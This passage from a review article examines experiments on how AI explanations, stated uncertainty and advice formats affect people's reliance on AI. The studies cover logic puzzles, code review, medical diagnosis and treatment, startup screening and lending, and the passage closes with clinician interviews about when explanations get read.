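On the logic questions, people given explanations scored higher than the AI (72.5% compared with 60%), which rarely happens in these experiments. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it helps when the explanation and the problem are both in words. A reader can check each step of the argument against the passage, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate sentences into shapes. The result also fits the idea that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, but a reader cannot verify a country's population or a fair price for a car from a written explanation alone.

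The result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Only four of the logic questions came with wrong advice, so one or two explanations with an obvious gap could have produced much of the benefit. The two tasks also differed in the models, the explanations and the quality of the probabilities, and the revised paper states that the study cannot separate these causes. The students had a good reason to check, since they earned 10 shekels for each right answer, far more than most online studies pay.

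The first version concluded that ratings of trust and clarity predict performance poorly. Its averages do not support this very well, because in both tasks people were most accurate with the display they trusted most.

### Stated uncertainty

A language model can indicate uncertainty in words or as a number. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which models used phrases of uncertainty or highlighted the doubtful parts of their answers. They report that some of these methods improved reliance and others did not. Experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggest one reason for the mixed results. On the visual puzzles, the model often spread its probabilities over several answers, which gave people a reason to look again. On the logic questions, it often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer, and people who saw the probabilities did no better than people who saw the advice alone.

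The certainty figure an AI gives with its verdict influences people even when it carries no information about whether the verdict is right. Warren and colleagues balanced their claims so that certainty was high equally often for right and wrong verdicts, so paying attention to it could not help. Participants still used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was above 50%, compared with 46.5% when it was below.

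Explaining the model's uncertainty in prose was not clearly better than giving a percentage. In one case, the model labelled a claim about windmills false with 31% certainty. According to the explanation, one passage contradicted the claim, which raised the model's certainty, while other passages matched the claim's wording, which lowered it. Some participants found such explanations useful for deciding when to be sceptical, but others found them confusing. A verdict is also hard to interpret when the model gives it less than a 50% chance of being correct.

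A model's uncertainty can instead determine whether the AI or the person makes the decision. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if the system had used the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and the student's answer otherwise. Students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves were 60.5% accurate. The calculation reused existing answers, and the experiment did not test such a system with students. Such a system would fail wherever the model is confidently wrong, as it often was on the logic questions.

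### Length and detail

Longer explanations give readers more to check but take longer to read. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to real software. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, recommended a decision on each. Every participant saw three changes with only the recommendation, three with a list of reasons as well, and three with both a list of reasons and detailed explanations attached to highlighted lines of code.

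| | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement | 66.7% | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| Average time per change (seconds) | 164 | 148 | 166 |

Participants trusted the AI most when it gave the most detail, but agreed with it most when it gave only its reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail makes a system look credible but also gives users more to object to. Participants explained each decision in writing, and all the comments that questioned the AI's reasoning were responses to the version with details. One person noticed that the AI's argument contradicted its recommendation.

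The evidence that agreement peaks with reasons, the middle level of detail, is weak. After correction for multiple comparisons, agreement was significantly higher with reasons than with the recommendation only, but not significantly higher than with full details (p = 0.063). The study also used only nine code changes, and a programming error made some of them appear more often with one version than another, so some of the differences may come from the code itself.

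The recommendation always matched the software project's actual decision, so agreement was the same as accuracy. By that measure, the details made people's decisions worse by prompting objections. The same objections might have helped with flawed recommendations, but the experiment included none.

The shorter version was also long, with reasons averaging 320 words and details adding another 473. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading both would take 3.3 minutes, but participants spent an average of only 2.8 minutes reading the code and the review and writing their answer. Many must have skimmed or skipped the details, which appeared only when they moved the cursor over a highlighted line. Some of the extra trust may therefore come from seeing that details were available.

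Many assistants can also display the model's chain-of-thought. These traces can be much longer than an ordinary explanation, so readers are likely to skim them too. A trace can also be plausible without being faithful, in Sun's terms, so a reader who finds no error in it may have checked an argument for the answer but not the process that produced the answer.

### Explaining only when trust is low

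If explanations raise agreement with most advice, a system could show them only to users who agree too little. *Adjust for Trust* tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. Each person worked through 30 problems in a two-step design. After each problem, they learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

These ratings predicted what people did on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

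The researchers then adapted the explanations to the ratings. When trust was below 5, the AI added three or four sentences in support of its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. They first tested each kind of explanation separately, in groups of 30 lay people or 20 doctors:

- Supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low.
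- Counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high.

Accuracy also improved in both cases. Showing the explanations all the time worked less well, and doing so with supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. A version that switched between the two kinds did better across all decisions than either kind alone.

The largest effects come from comparisons that are not fully randomized. The researchers assigned people to groups at random but compared only the decisions people made while their trust was low or high. An explanation can change trust, so the low-trust decisions in one group may come from different people or harder problems than those in another. Comparing all decisions avoids this problem, and the improvements were then mostly smaller but in the same direction.

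Some of the benefit may also come from slowing people down, because when they saw a supporting explanation, they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In a separate test, a 10-second pause without an explanation reduced overreliance among people with high trust. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown for 10 seconds before its advice, did not reduce underreliance among people with low trust.

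A system like this needs a measure of each user's trust. The researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour, but the estimates were inaccurate, so a working version would have to keep asking users. The method also responds to the user's trust, not to whether the advice is right. It works best when low trust is a mistake, as it often was here, because the AI was right on 64% to 71% of the problems. A user with good reason to distrust a worse AI would receive extra arguments for its wrong answers.

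## Experiments with clinicians

Doctors and nurses know far more about illness than most online participants know about loans or wild mushrooms, so they should be better at using an explanation to check an AI's advice. In the sepsis trial, physicians did much better than the AI when its treatment advice was poor, but that trial compared recommendations to warnings, not types of explanation. Other experiments, mostly on diagnosis, have given clinicians the same kind of advice with different explanations.

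### Agreement and trust in a strep throat experiment

Strep throat is a bacterial infection that doctors treat with antibiotics. It is hard to diagnose over video because doctors can't easily tell it from a viral sore throat without a laboratory test. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, tested whether an AI that analyzes smartphone photographs of the throat could help clinicians diagnose it. The participants were 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely: 60 physician assistants, 48 physicians and 13 nurse practitioners.

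Each clinician judged eight patients from a photograph and a short description. For the first four, they saw the Modified Centor Score, a standard checklist that estimates the chance of strep throat from age, fever, cough, swollen glands and pus on the tonsils. For the other four, they saw a verdict of positive or negative from a mock-up AI, with one of three displays chosen at random:

- Performance figures gave the AI's general accuracy in detecting and ruling out strep throat, beside the same figures for a laboratory test.
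- Feature contributions were bars for four visible signs, such as redness and pus.
- Similar cases were two earlier patients who resembled this one and had the same verdict, plus two patients with the opposite verdict.

The clinicians diagnosed each patient and then chose between supportive care, antibiotics and a strep test.

| | Centor Score | Performance figures | Feature contributions | Similar cases |
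|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Recognised strep throat when present | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Ruled it out when absent | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Understanding (1 to 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |
| Asked for a test when strep throat was absent | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

Clinicians agreed with the AI much more often than with the Centor Score, whichever display they saw. But those who saw performance figures or feature contributions trusted the AI significantly less than the score and asked for more tests. Among those who saw similar cases, neither trust nor testing differed significantly between the AI and the score.

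Gomez and colleagues suggest that the AI influenced clinicians who consciously distrusted it. The diagnosis question also forced a choice between positive and negative, so a clinician who doubted the AI might have followed it because they had no better evidence. The question about the next step let that clinician act on the doubt by ordering a test. Because a strep test is also normal care, asking for one is only an indirect sign of distrust.

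Agreement with the Centor Score was low partly because of how Gomez and colleagues counted it. The score put the chance of strep throat at 11–17% for patients who had it and 5–10% for patients who did not. The researchers treated 11–17% as advice to diagnose strep throat, so a clinician who read it as "probably not strep" counted as disagreeing. A clinician who answered "negative" for every patient would have agreed only half the time. The AI gave a plain diagnosis, which is much easier to agree with.

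Clinicians always used the score before the AI, and for different patients, so practice or easier cases could also explain some of the AI's advantage. The three AI displays are easier to compare with each other because the researchers assigned them at random. Clinicians who saw similar cases agreed with the AI more than those who saw feature contributions (p = 0.004), and they were better at ruling out strep throat (p = 0.001). Trust, understanding and testing did not differ significantly between the three displays.

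The AI's verdict was always right, so the experiment could not have detected overreliance, which similar cases seemed to increase in the bird experiment. The researchers picked the similar cases by hand, and a real system might find less convincing ones. No group saw the verdict alone, so the results do not show whether any display was better than no explanation.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, compared advice with and without an explanation. They asked 28 health workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors, to read two patients' medical histories and estimate each patient's chance of a heart attack in the near future. The participants then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their estimate. For one patient, they saw only the prediction. For the other, the AI also highlighted the past diagnoses that had influenced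 it most and showed diagnoses absent from the history that would have changed its prediction.

The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (p = 0.002), so at least half of the participants ignored the prediction when it came without an explanation. The researchers treated the AI's prediction as an estimate of 100%, so a nurse who started at 40% and gave the advice a weight of 0.31 would move to about 59%.

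Trust ratings (p = 0.88) and participants' change in confidence after the advice (p = 0.87) hardly differed between the two versions. Many participants were dissatisfied with the explanation that had influenced them. One doctor complained that it made the decision "lengthy and arduous".

This experiment was very small, with one estimate per person for each version. The AI had correctly predicted both patients' heart attacks, so the experiment could not show overreliance. The researchers' formula also ignores the direction of a change, so someone who lowered their estimate after seeing the prediction would count as having followed it.

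### Wrong advice about chest X-rays

Experiments that include wrong advice have less favourable results. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two, and none of the advice came with an explanation. Human experts had prepared all of it, but some participants were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

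Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice among radiologists, and 38 points lower among the other physicians.

Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians were "susceptible", meaning that they gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Each person received only two pieces of wrong advice, so these figures may exaggerate the differences between individuals. Radiologists were right about half the time when the advice was wrong. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of getting each of these cases right, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right, which is close to the actual 28% for each.

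A 2024 experiment with 220 physicians used the same eight X-rays and added explanations. Some physicians saw a "local" explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the AI's advice. Others saw a "global" explanation, a typical X-ray of the AI's suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's X-ray. The "global" format is closer to example-based explanations than to global feature importance.

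| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice (seconds) | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Average time on wrong advice (seconds) | 19.6 | 23.5 |

The box improved diagnoses when the AI's advice was right (p < 0.001) and made no clear difference when the advice was wrong (p = 0.39). Physicians who saw a box also agreed with the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right. The researchers interpret this as "reliance without verification". Physicians can still check advice quickly, since a box shows them where to look, but if the box had made checking more effective, they should have caught more of the wrong advice, and there was no sign that they did.

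The physicians rated the advice about equally useful with either format, so they may not have noticed that the box affected them. As in the strep throat experiment, nobody saw the advice without an explanation.

### Highlights from a biased model

A box around a suspicious area of the lung may look reasonable even when the diagnosis is wrong, but an explanation that points to something irrelevant should be easier to reject. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, which the University of Michigan describes in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

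Each clinician first judged two patients without the AI. They then saw the AI's ratings for six more, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map, a form of feature contributions that colours the parts of the X-ray the model relied on. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients.

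| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI (points) | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | -11.3 | -9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost with a biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial is therefore consistent with a moderate benefit, but it rules out heat maps fully protecting clinicians from this kind of bias.

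This result counts more heavily against explanations than most of the experiments with lay people, because these clinicians had the knowledge to see the problem. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so a model that relies on bones to detect it is suspect. Jabbour comments that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A patch of colour over a bone shows which part of the image the model used, but the clinician still has to work out that the model was using the bone to estimate the patient's age.

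Heat maps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction and 88.5% accurate when they also saw a heat map. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. This fits with another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which found mixed results across clinical studies.

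### A language model's reasoning

A written explanation can state reasons that a reader would have to infer from a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. Three groups had help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The first got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second got five possible diagnoses with short reasons, and the third got step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. A fourth group had no AI help.

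| | Single diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (points) | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis that came with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Physicians did clearly better with AI than without it only when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.001). They also did better with this reasoning than with a single diagnosis (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's mistakes.

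The last row of the table does not support that conclusion, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a single diagnosis. A simpler account is that the AI was right more often when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists who followed it were right more often too. The researchers checked this by looking only at cases where the AI was either right in every format or wrong in every format. On those cases, radiologists were 94.0% accurate with the reasoning, 95.8% with five diagnoses and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

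That check leaves out many of the cases where the format could have made a difference. Another analysis adjusted for whether the AI was right, and radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better than those who saw a single diagnosis (p = 0.016). An experiment that showed every group the same diagnoses and changed only the text around them would settle the question.

Radiologists relied too heavily on the list of five diagnoses, usually accepting the first item even when it was wrong. This was surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid fixing on one idea too early. The comparison between formats is rough, because the AI made its mistakes on different cases in each one.

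### Experts and novices

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with different amounts of medical training. In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Participants saw its prediction and confidence either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

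| Change in lay people's accuracy (points) | Prediction only | Heat map | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| When the AI was wrong | -14.6 | -15.3 | -17.0 | -21.1 |
| Overall | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Each format that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions, and the extra harm compared with the prediction alone was significant (p = 0.035). They added 4.8 points to the benefit of right advice and 6.5 points to the damage from wrong advice. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the two effects cancel out when:

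4.8 × *a* = 6.5 × (1 - *a*)

This gives an accuracy of about 58%. If the AI is more accurate than that, written explanations would raise lay people's average accuracy but make the AI's mistakes more harmful. Some mistakes matter more than others, since a person who takes a melanoma for a mole may delay treatment.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of various skin diseases and typing in up to three possible diagnoses. Without the AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points with the prediction alone and 18 with a written explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27).

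Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead researcher's department, similarly reports that the effect weakens sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

This conclusion is doubtful because the physicians started out right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who swaps one wrong diagnosis for a different wrong one from the AI has relied on bad advice, but the accuracy score stays the same. Lay people started at about 70% on a question with two answers, so every switch to the wrong answer lowered their score.

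Xu and colleagues also gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. They called participants "deferential" if the participants were right only when the AI was right, and such participants were more common among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). This is better evidence that training helps, but the measure has the same problem. A student who never looked at the advice would also count as deferential if the cases they got wrong were the ones the AI got wrong.

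Written explanations did benefit physicians in one way. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations than without AI (correlations of 0.49 and 0.08, p = 0.018). The timing of the advice may also matter. When physicians saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher among those with written explanations. However, final accuracy did not differ significantly with timing for physicians (p = 0.57) or lay people (p = 0.65).

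The X-ray experiments show the effect of expertise more directly, because radiologists and other physicians judged the same images. Radiologists were better at recognising bad advice. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, they rated wrong advice 1.0 point lower than right advice, compared with 0.4 points for the other physicians. Ratings of usefulness followed a similar pattern in the 2024 experiment. Radiologists were also right more often when the advice was wrong, about 50% of the time compared with 38%. But they were more accurate with right advice too, so wrong advice reduced their accuracy by just as many percentage points. Expertise seems to have improved their judgement of the advice more than it reduced their dependence on it.

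Expertise may also change which explanations help. In the 2024 experiment, when the advice was right, a box on the X-ray helped non-radiologists more than a typical X-ray shown for comparison, but only if the AI reported high confidence. Radiologists benefited more from the box only if the AI reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that high-confidence boxes impressed the less expert physicians, while low-confidence comparison images made radiologists sceptical. However, they also made the boxes more precise and the comparison images clearer when confidence was high, so the effects of reported confidence and explanation quality cannot be separated. Expertise was also relative, because 166 of the 220 physicians were still in specialist training.

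### Advice about treatment

Fewer experiments have varied explanations of treatment advice. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, tested 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support systems. They confirmed or rejected prescriptions on a mock-up of a familiar screen, where an AI gave both right and wrong recommendations. Each practitioner saw several formats: no explanation, a local explanation of the single case, similar examples, a counterfactual, and a global explanation of the model.

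Practitioners differed in how much they thought an explanation helped them trust the AI appropriately, depending on its format and whether the display suited the constraints of their job. In *Clinical decision support*, a summary of the study for a catalogue of research on trust, Lu notes that all these kinds of explanation can create a risk of overreliance, and lists the measure of trust as self-reported. Clinicians' ratings and decisions often diverged in the other experiments, so the practitioners' opinions of a format are weak evidence of how it would affect their prescriptions.

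*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to test whether the content of an explanation matters for treatment. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw how much each feature had contributed to it. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled these contributions so that they no longer matched the right features. The score combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. It is hard to interpret because an explanation could count as beneficial even if it only made clinicians more confident in the same dose.

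None of these explanations forecast what would happen to the patient under each treatment, as the sepsis and radiation systems did.

### What a vignette leaves out

Nearly all of these experiments used vignettes, short written cases that clinicians judged on a screen. Vignettes let researchers give many clinicians the same patient and the same wrong advice, which would be unethical with real patients. But they leave out much of what clinicians normally use to catch a mistake. Primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment had a photograph but could not examine the patient or ask about symptoms, and the radiologists' case descriptions averaged 55 words. In practice, a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can order a test, wait a day or ask a colleague. The strep throat experiment allowed one such step, and clinicians used it often.

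Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually review a case before asking a colleague for advice, and can then question the colleague about it. In their experiment, participants saw the advice from the start and could not ask questions about it. They also note that an online study cannot reproduce the risk of a real decision.

These differences could change the results in either direction. A mistake does far more harm in a hospital than in a survey, which should give clinicians more reason to check the advice, but they may have less time to do so. They use the same system for months, so they can learn where it fails, but they may also stop looking closely if it is nearly always right. In the X-ray experiments, a quarter of the advice was wrong, and clinicians may react quite differently to an error when they see only one in a hundred cases.

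These experiments also leave out the patient, who has to accept the decision. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 members of the German public to imagine being the patient in four eye consultations. Participants trusted the doctor's decision less when an AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features of the retina (5.00 compared with 5.37 out of 7). Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly.

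In a second experiment with 570 people, this gap in trust appeared when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor first examined the images alone. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong AI suggestion would bias the doctor's judgement.

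## Field experiments, interviews and users' choices

In vignette experiments, doctors see the explanation on the screen and make a decision, but people at work often have a long queue of cases and can leave the explanation unopened. Researchers have tested some of these working conditions in a field experiment on screening new ventures and in a lending study where explanations were optional. In interviews, people also give reasons for their choices that neither study could record.

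### Screening early-stage innovations

MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises, receives more applications than its staff can easily screen. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could help, using 48 real submissions to a health equity competition. The 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions about whether to advance a submission to the next round. Of the screeners, 72 were staff, reviewers or others connected with MIT Solve, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates. Press accounts such as *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) wrongly describe them all as experienced evaluators.

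GPT-4 judged each submission on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether a prototype existed, and two called for judgement, such as whether the submission was good enough to justify an outside reviewer's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI, the AI's recommendations alone, or the recommendations with a written rationale. The table shows how often screeners agreed with the AI. The last two rows come from the published pass rates.

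| AI's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Advance | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a judgement criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and adding the rationale raised it by only 2 more. With about 1,000 decisions in each condition, the 2-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly -2 to 6 points, treating decisions as independent).

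When the AI rejected a submission on a matter of judgement, the rationale raised agreement by about 12 points (p = 0.006), and experts and students reacted in much the same way. The rationale made no clear difference when the rejection was factual (p = 0.69). Screeners can check an application for a prototype, but they can't settle from the application whether an idea is good enough, so a confidently written rationale can persuade them more easily.

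Whether the extra rejections were mistakes depends on what counts as a good submission. The researchers used ratings by outside experts, and their conclusions have changed between versions of the paper. In the first, screeners who saw only the recommendation chose better submissions than those who also saw a rationale and those without AI. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both AI groups did better than people without AI. In the 2026 version, as quoted by Wright, again only the recommendation without a rationale improved choices, and rationales led screeners to reject more submissions that the experts would have advanced. In all three versions, adding a rationale did not improve quality over the recommendation alone, but it is less certain whether it also cancelled the recommendation's benefit.

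The 2026 version also says that rationales "suppress productive overrides" (cases where a person rightly overrules the AI) because people read the text instead of checking for themselves. The mouse-click data in the first version only partly support this. On factual rejections, more clicking was associated with more overruling of the AI in the rationale group than in the group without AI. But screeners chose how much to click, and those who already doubted the AI may have clicked more to find reasons to overrule it.

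The conditions probably encouraged people to rely on the AI. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each submission, but the rationales for the five criteria were about 200 words each, so reading them all would have taken about four minutes. About 63 people screened each submission, instead of MIT Solve's usual two, so a single careless decision mattered less than usual.

The experiment also compared only one written explanation format with no explanation. Few organisations have randomly varied the type of explanation in a system they use, so there is little comparable evidence on how feature contributions or counterfactuals affect people at work.

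### Choosing not to know

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied whether people open an explanation when they have the choice. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 people took part, and each saw two unemployed people who had asked for $10,000. An AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or fund both. The loans were real, but each participant's answer had only a small chance of deciding them.

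Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), lists three versions of the explanation. One vaguely describes how the model works. The other two add SHAP feature contributions, either for financial details alone or for race and gender as well.

About 80% of participants chose to open the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to open the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary of the study, reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 only if the loan was repaid. The second group was more likely to open the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

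This could mean that someone who wants the money back and already knows the risk does not need the AI's reasons. Chan tested this by replacing the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, such as whether a phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two payment groups then almost disappeared. People with money at stake seem to have avoided learning that the AI had counted race or gender against a borrower so that they could take the profitable option with an easier conscience.

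They had some reason to expect that seeing the explanation would make the decision harder. When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to fund both borrowers. Altiorem also reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%.

The usual measures of reliance would be misleading here. The AI's advice was still the most profitable choice, so a researcher who scored decisions by profit would count the extra disagreement as underreliance, even though these participants had understood the explanation and objected to what it showed.

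A second experiment removed fairness from the problem and measured how much people would pay for an explanation. The AI had labelled a borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and the explanation would reveal whether the gap was the reason. Participants named a price, then learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years studying for a professional certificate, and named a price again.

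The explanation had become more valuable, because participants now knew something that made the label doubtful only if it was based on the gap. Yet the average price fell by 25.6%, perhaps because people felt that the free information had already answered their question. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers walked participants through the reasoning.

This finding matters for the hope that users will combine explanations with their own knowledge. In the invented loan case, the lender who remembers a better credit report most needs to see "credit score -0.25", but people in that position may not realise that they should look at the explanation.

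Optional explanations also make laboratory results harder to apply. Suppose a format raises agreement by 10 percentage points among people who see it, and 45% of users open it. If those users are typical, agreement across all users rises by 4.5 points. But they are unlikely to be typical, because people decide whether to open an explanation partly by what they expect to find.

Chan's bonuses were tiny, and they differed between the two groups in size as well as in what they depended on. Real loan officers have more to gain from repaid loans, but they also answer to managers and regulators who may ask why they did not look.

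### What clinicians say they want

Interviews suggest that users also leave explanations closed because they already agree with the AI. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus. One provider said they might click for an explanation if the AI's risk level differed from their own impression, but probably not if the two matched. Wu and colleagues present this as a wider pattern but quote only this provider to support it.

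Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, based on interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. Senior staff would use the AI mostly as confirmation and look at its reasons mainly when it differed from what they expected. Junior staff would want more explanation because they are still learning. Only two of the 14 interviewees mentioned that experience affects the need for explanations, so this contrast is tentative too.

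The habit saves time, and it is consistent with the laboratory finding that users decided faster when the AI agreed with them. But users who follow it never see the AI's explanation when they and the AI make the same mistake. In the earlier example of twelve loans, the lender would miss the explanations for two of the AI's four mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues also asked what happens when two explanation methods conflict. They showed participants a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. With it, they showed the three factors that contributed most according to each method. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm highest, and the second left it out. For another patient, both methods included the right sign but ranked it differently.

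Most clinicians were not troubled by this. They would examine the patient whatever the listed reasons were, and six said they cared more about an accurate alert than an accurate explanation. A few were less comfortable, including a senior doctor who said a factor out of context could be enough to make them less certain.

Every alert in the scenarios was correct, so this tolerance may not extend to wrong alerts. When an alert is right, a bad explanation does little harm, since the clinician finds the problem at the bedside anyway. A false alarm with a convincing explanation could send a busy team to the wrong patient. Participants said that too many false alarms would destroy their trust, but the interviews could not show whether they would notice a false alarm from its explanation.

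In both studies, clinicians judged the AI against their own way of thinking. Twelve of the 14 in intensive care said in some form that they trusted a system more when it fitted how they saw the patient. Those in HIV care looked first for viral load and the count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV attacks), and several thought the model would also need data on housing and insurance. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) found the same at a Danish online clinic, where psychologists liked seeing the features for and against each prediction because this resembled clinical reasoning. They also valued plots of the model's uncertainty, but would trust the system only for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview.

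A clinician who trusts whichever explanation method names the expected vital sign is judging the methods by plausibility, but a method that names a surprising one may be more faithful to the model.

The HIV interviews also show how easily users mistake feature contributions for causes. Some clinicians wanted to know how much each factor contributed so that they could act on it. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from lack of transport, that would be the first thing to fix. But patients without transport may also be poorer or more isolated, so a lift to the clinic might reduce their risk much less than the display suggests.

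Another clinician had little use for a risk estimate, because viral load already gave one, and asked for "something to intervene on". That is closer to a request for predicted consequences. None of the clinicians saw a display of predicted consequences, however, and they might have found its forecasts no easier to accept than the physicians in the sepsis studies did.

Interviews can also reveal effects that an experiment with one person at a screen cannot. A junior doctor in intensive care worried that AI outputs would become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because colleagues trust data in black and white over someone's intuition. An explanation could therefore influence other clinicians even if it didn't change the mind of the person who first read it.

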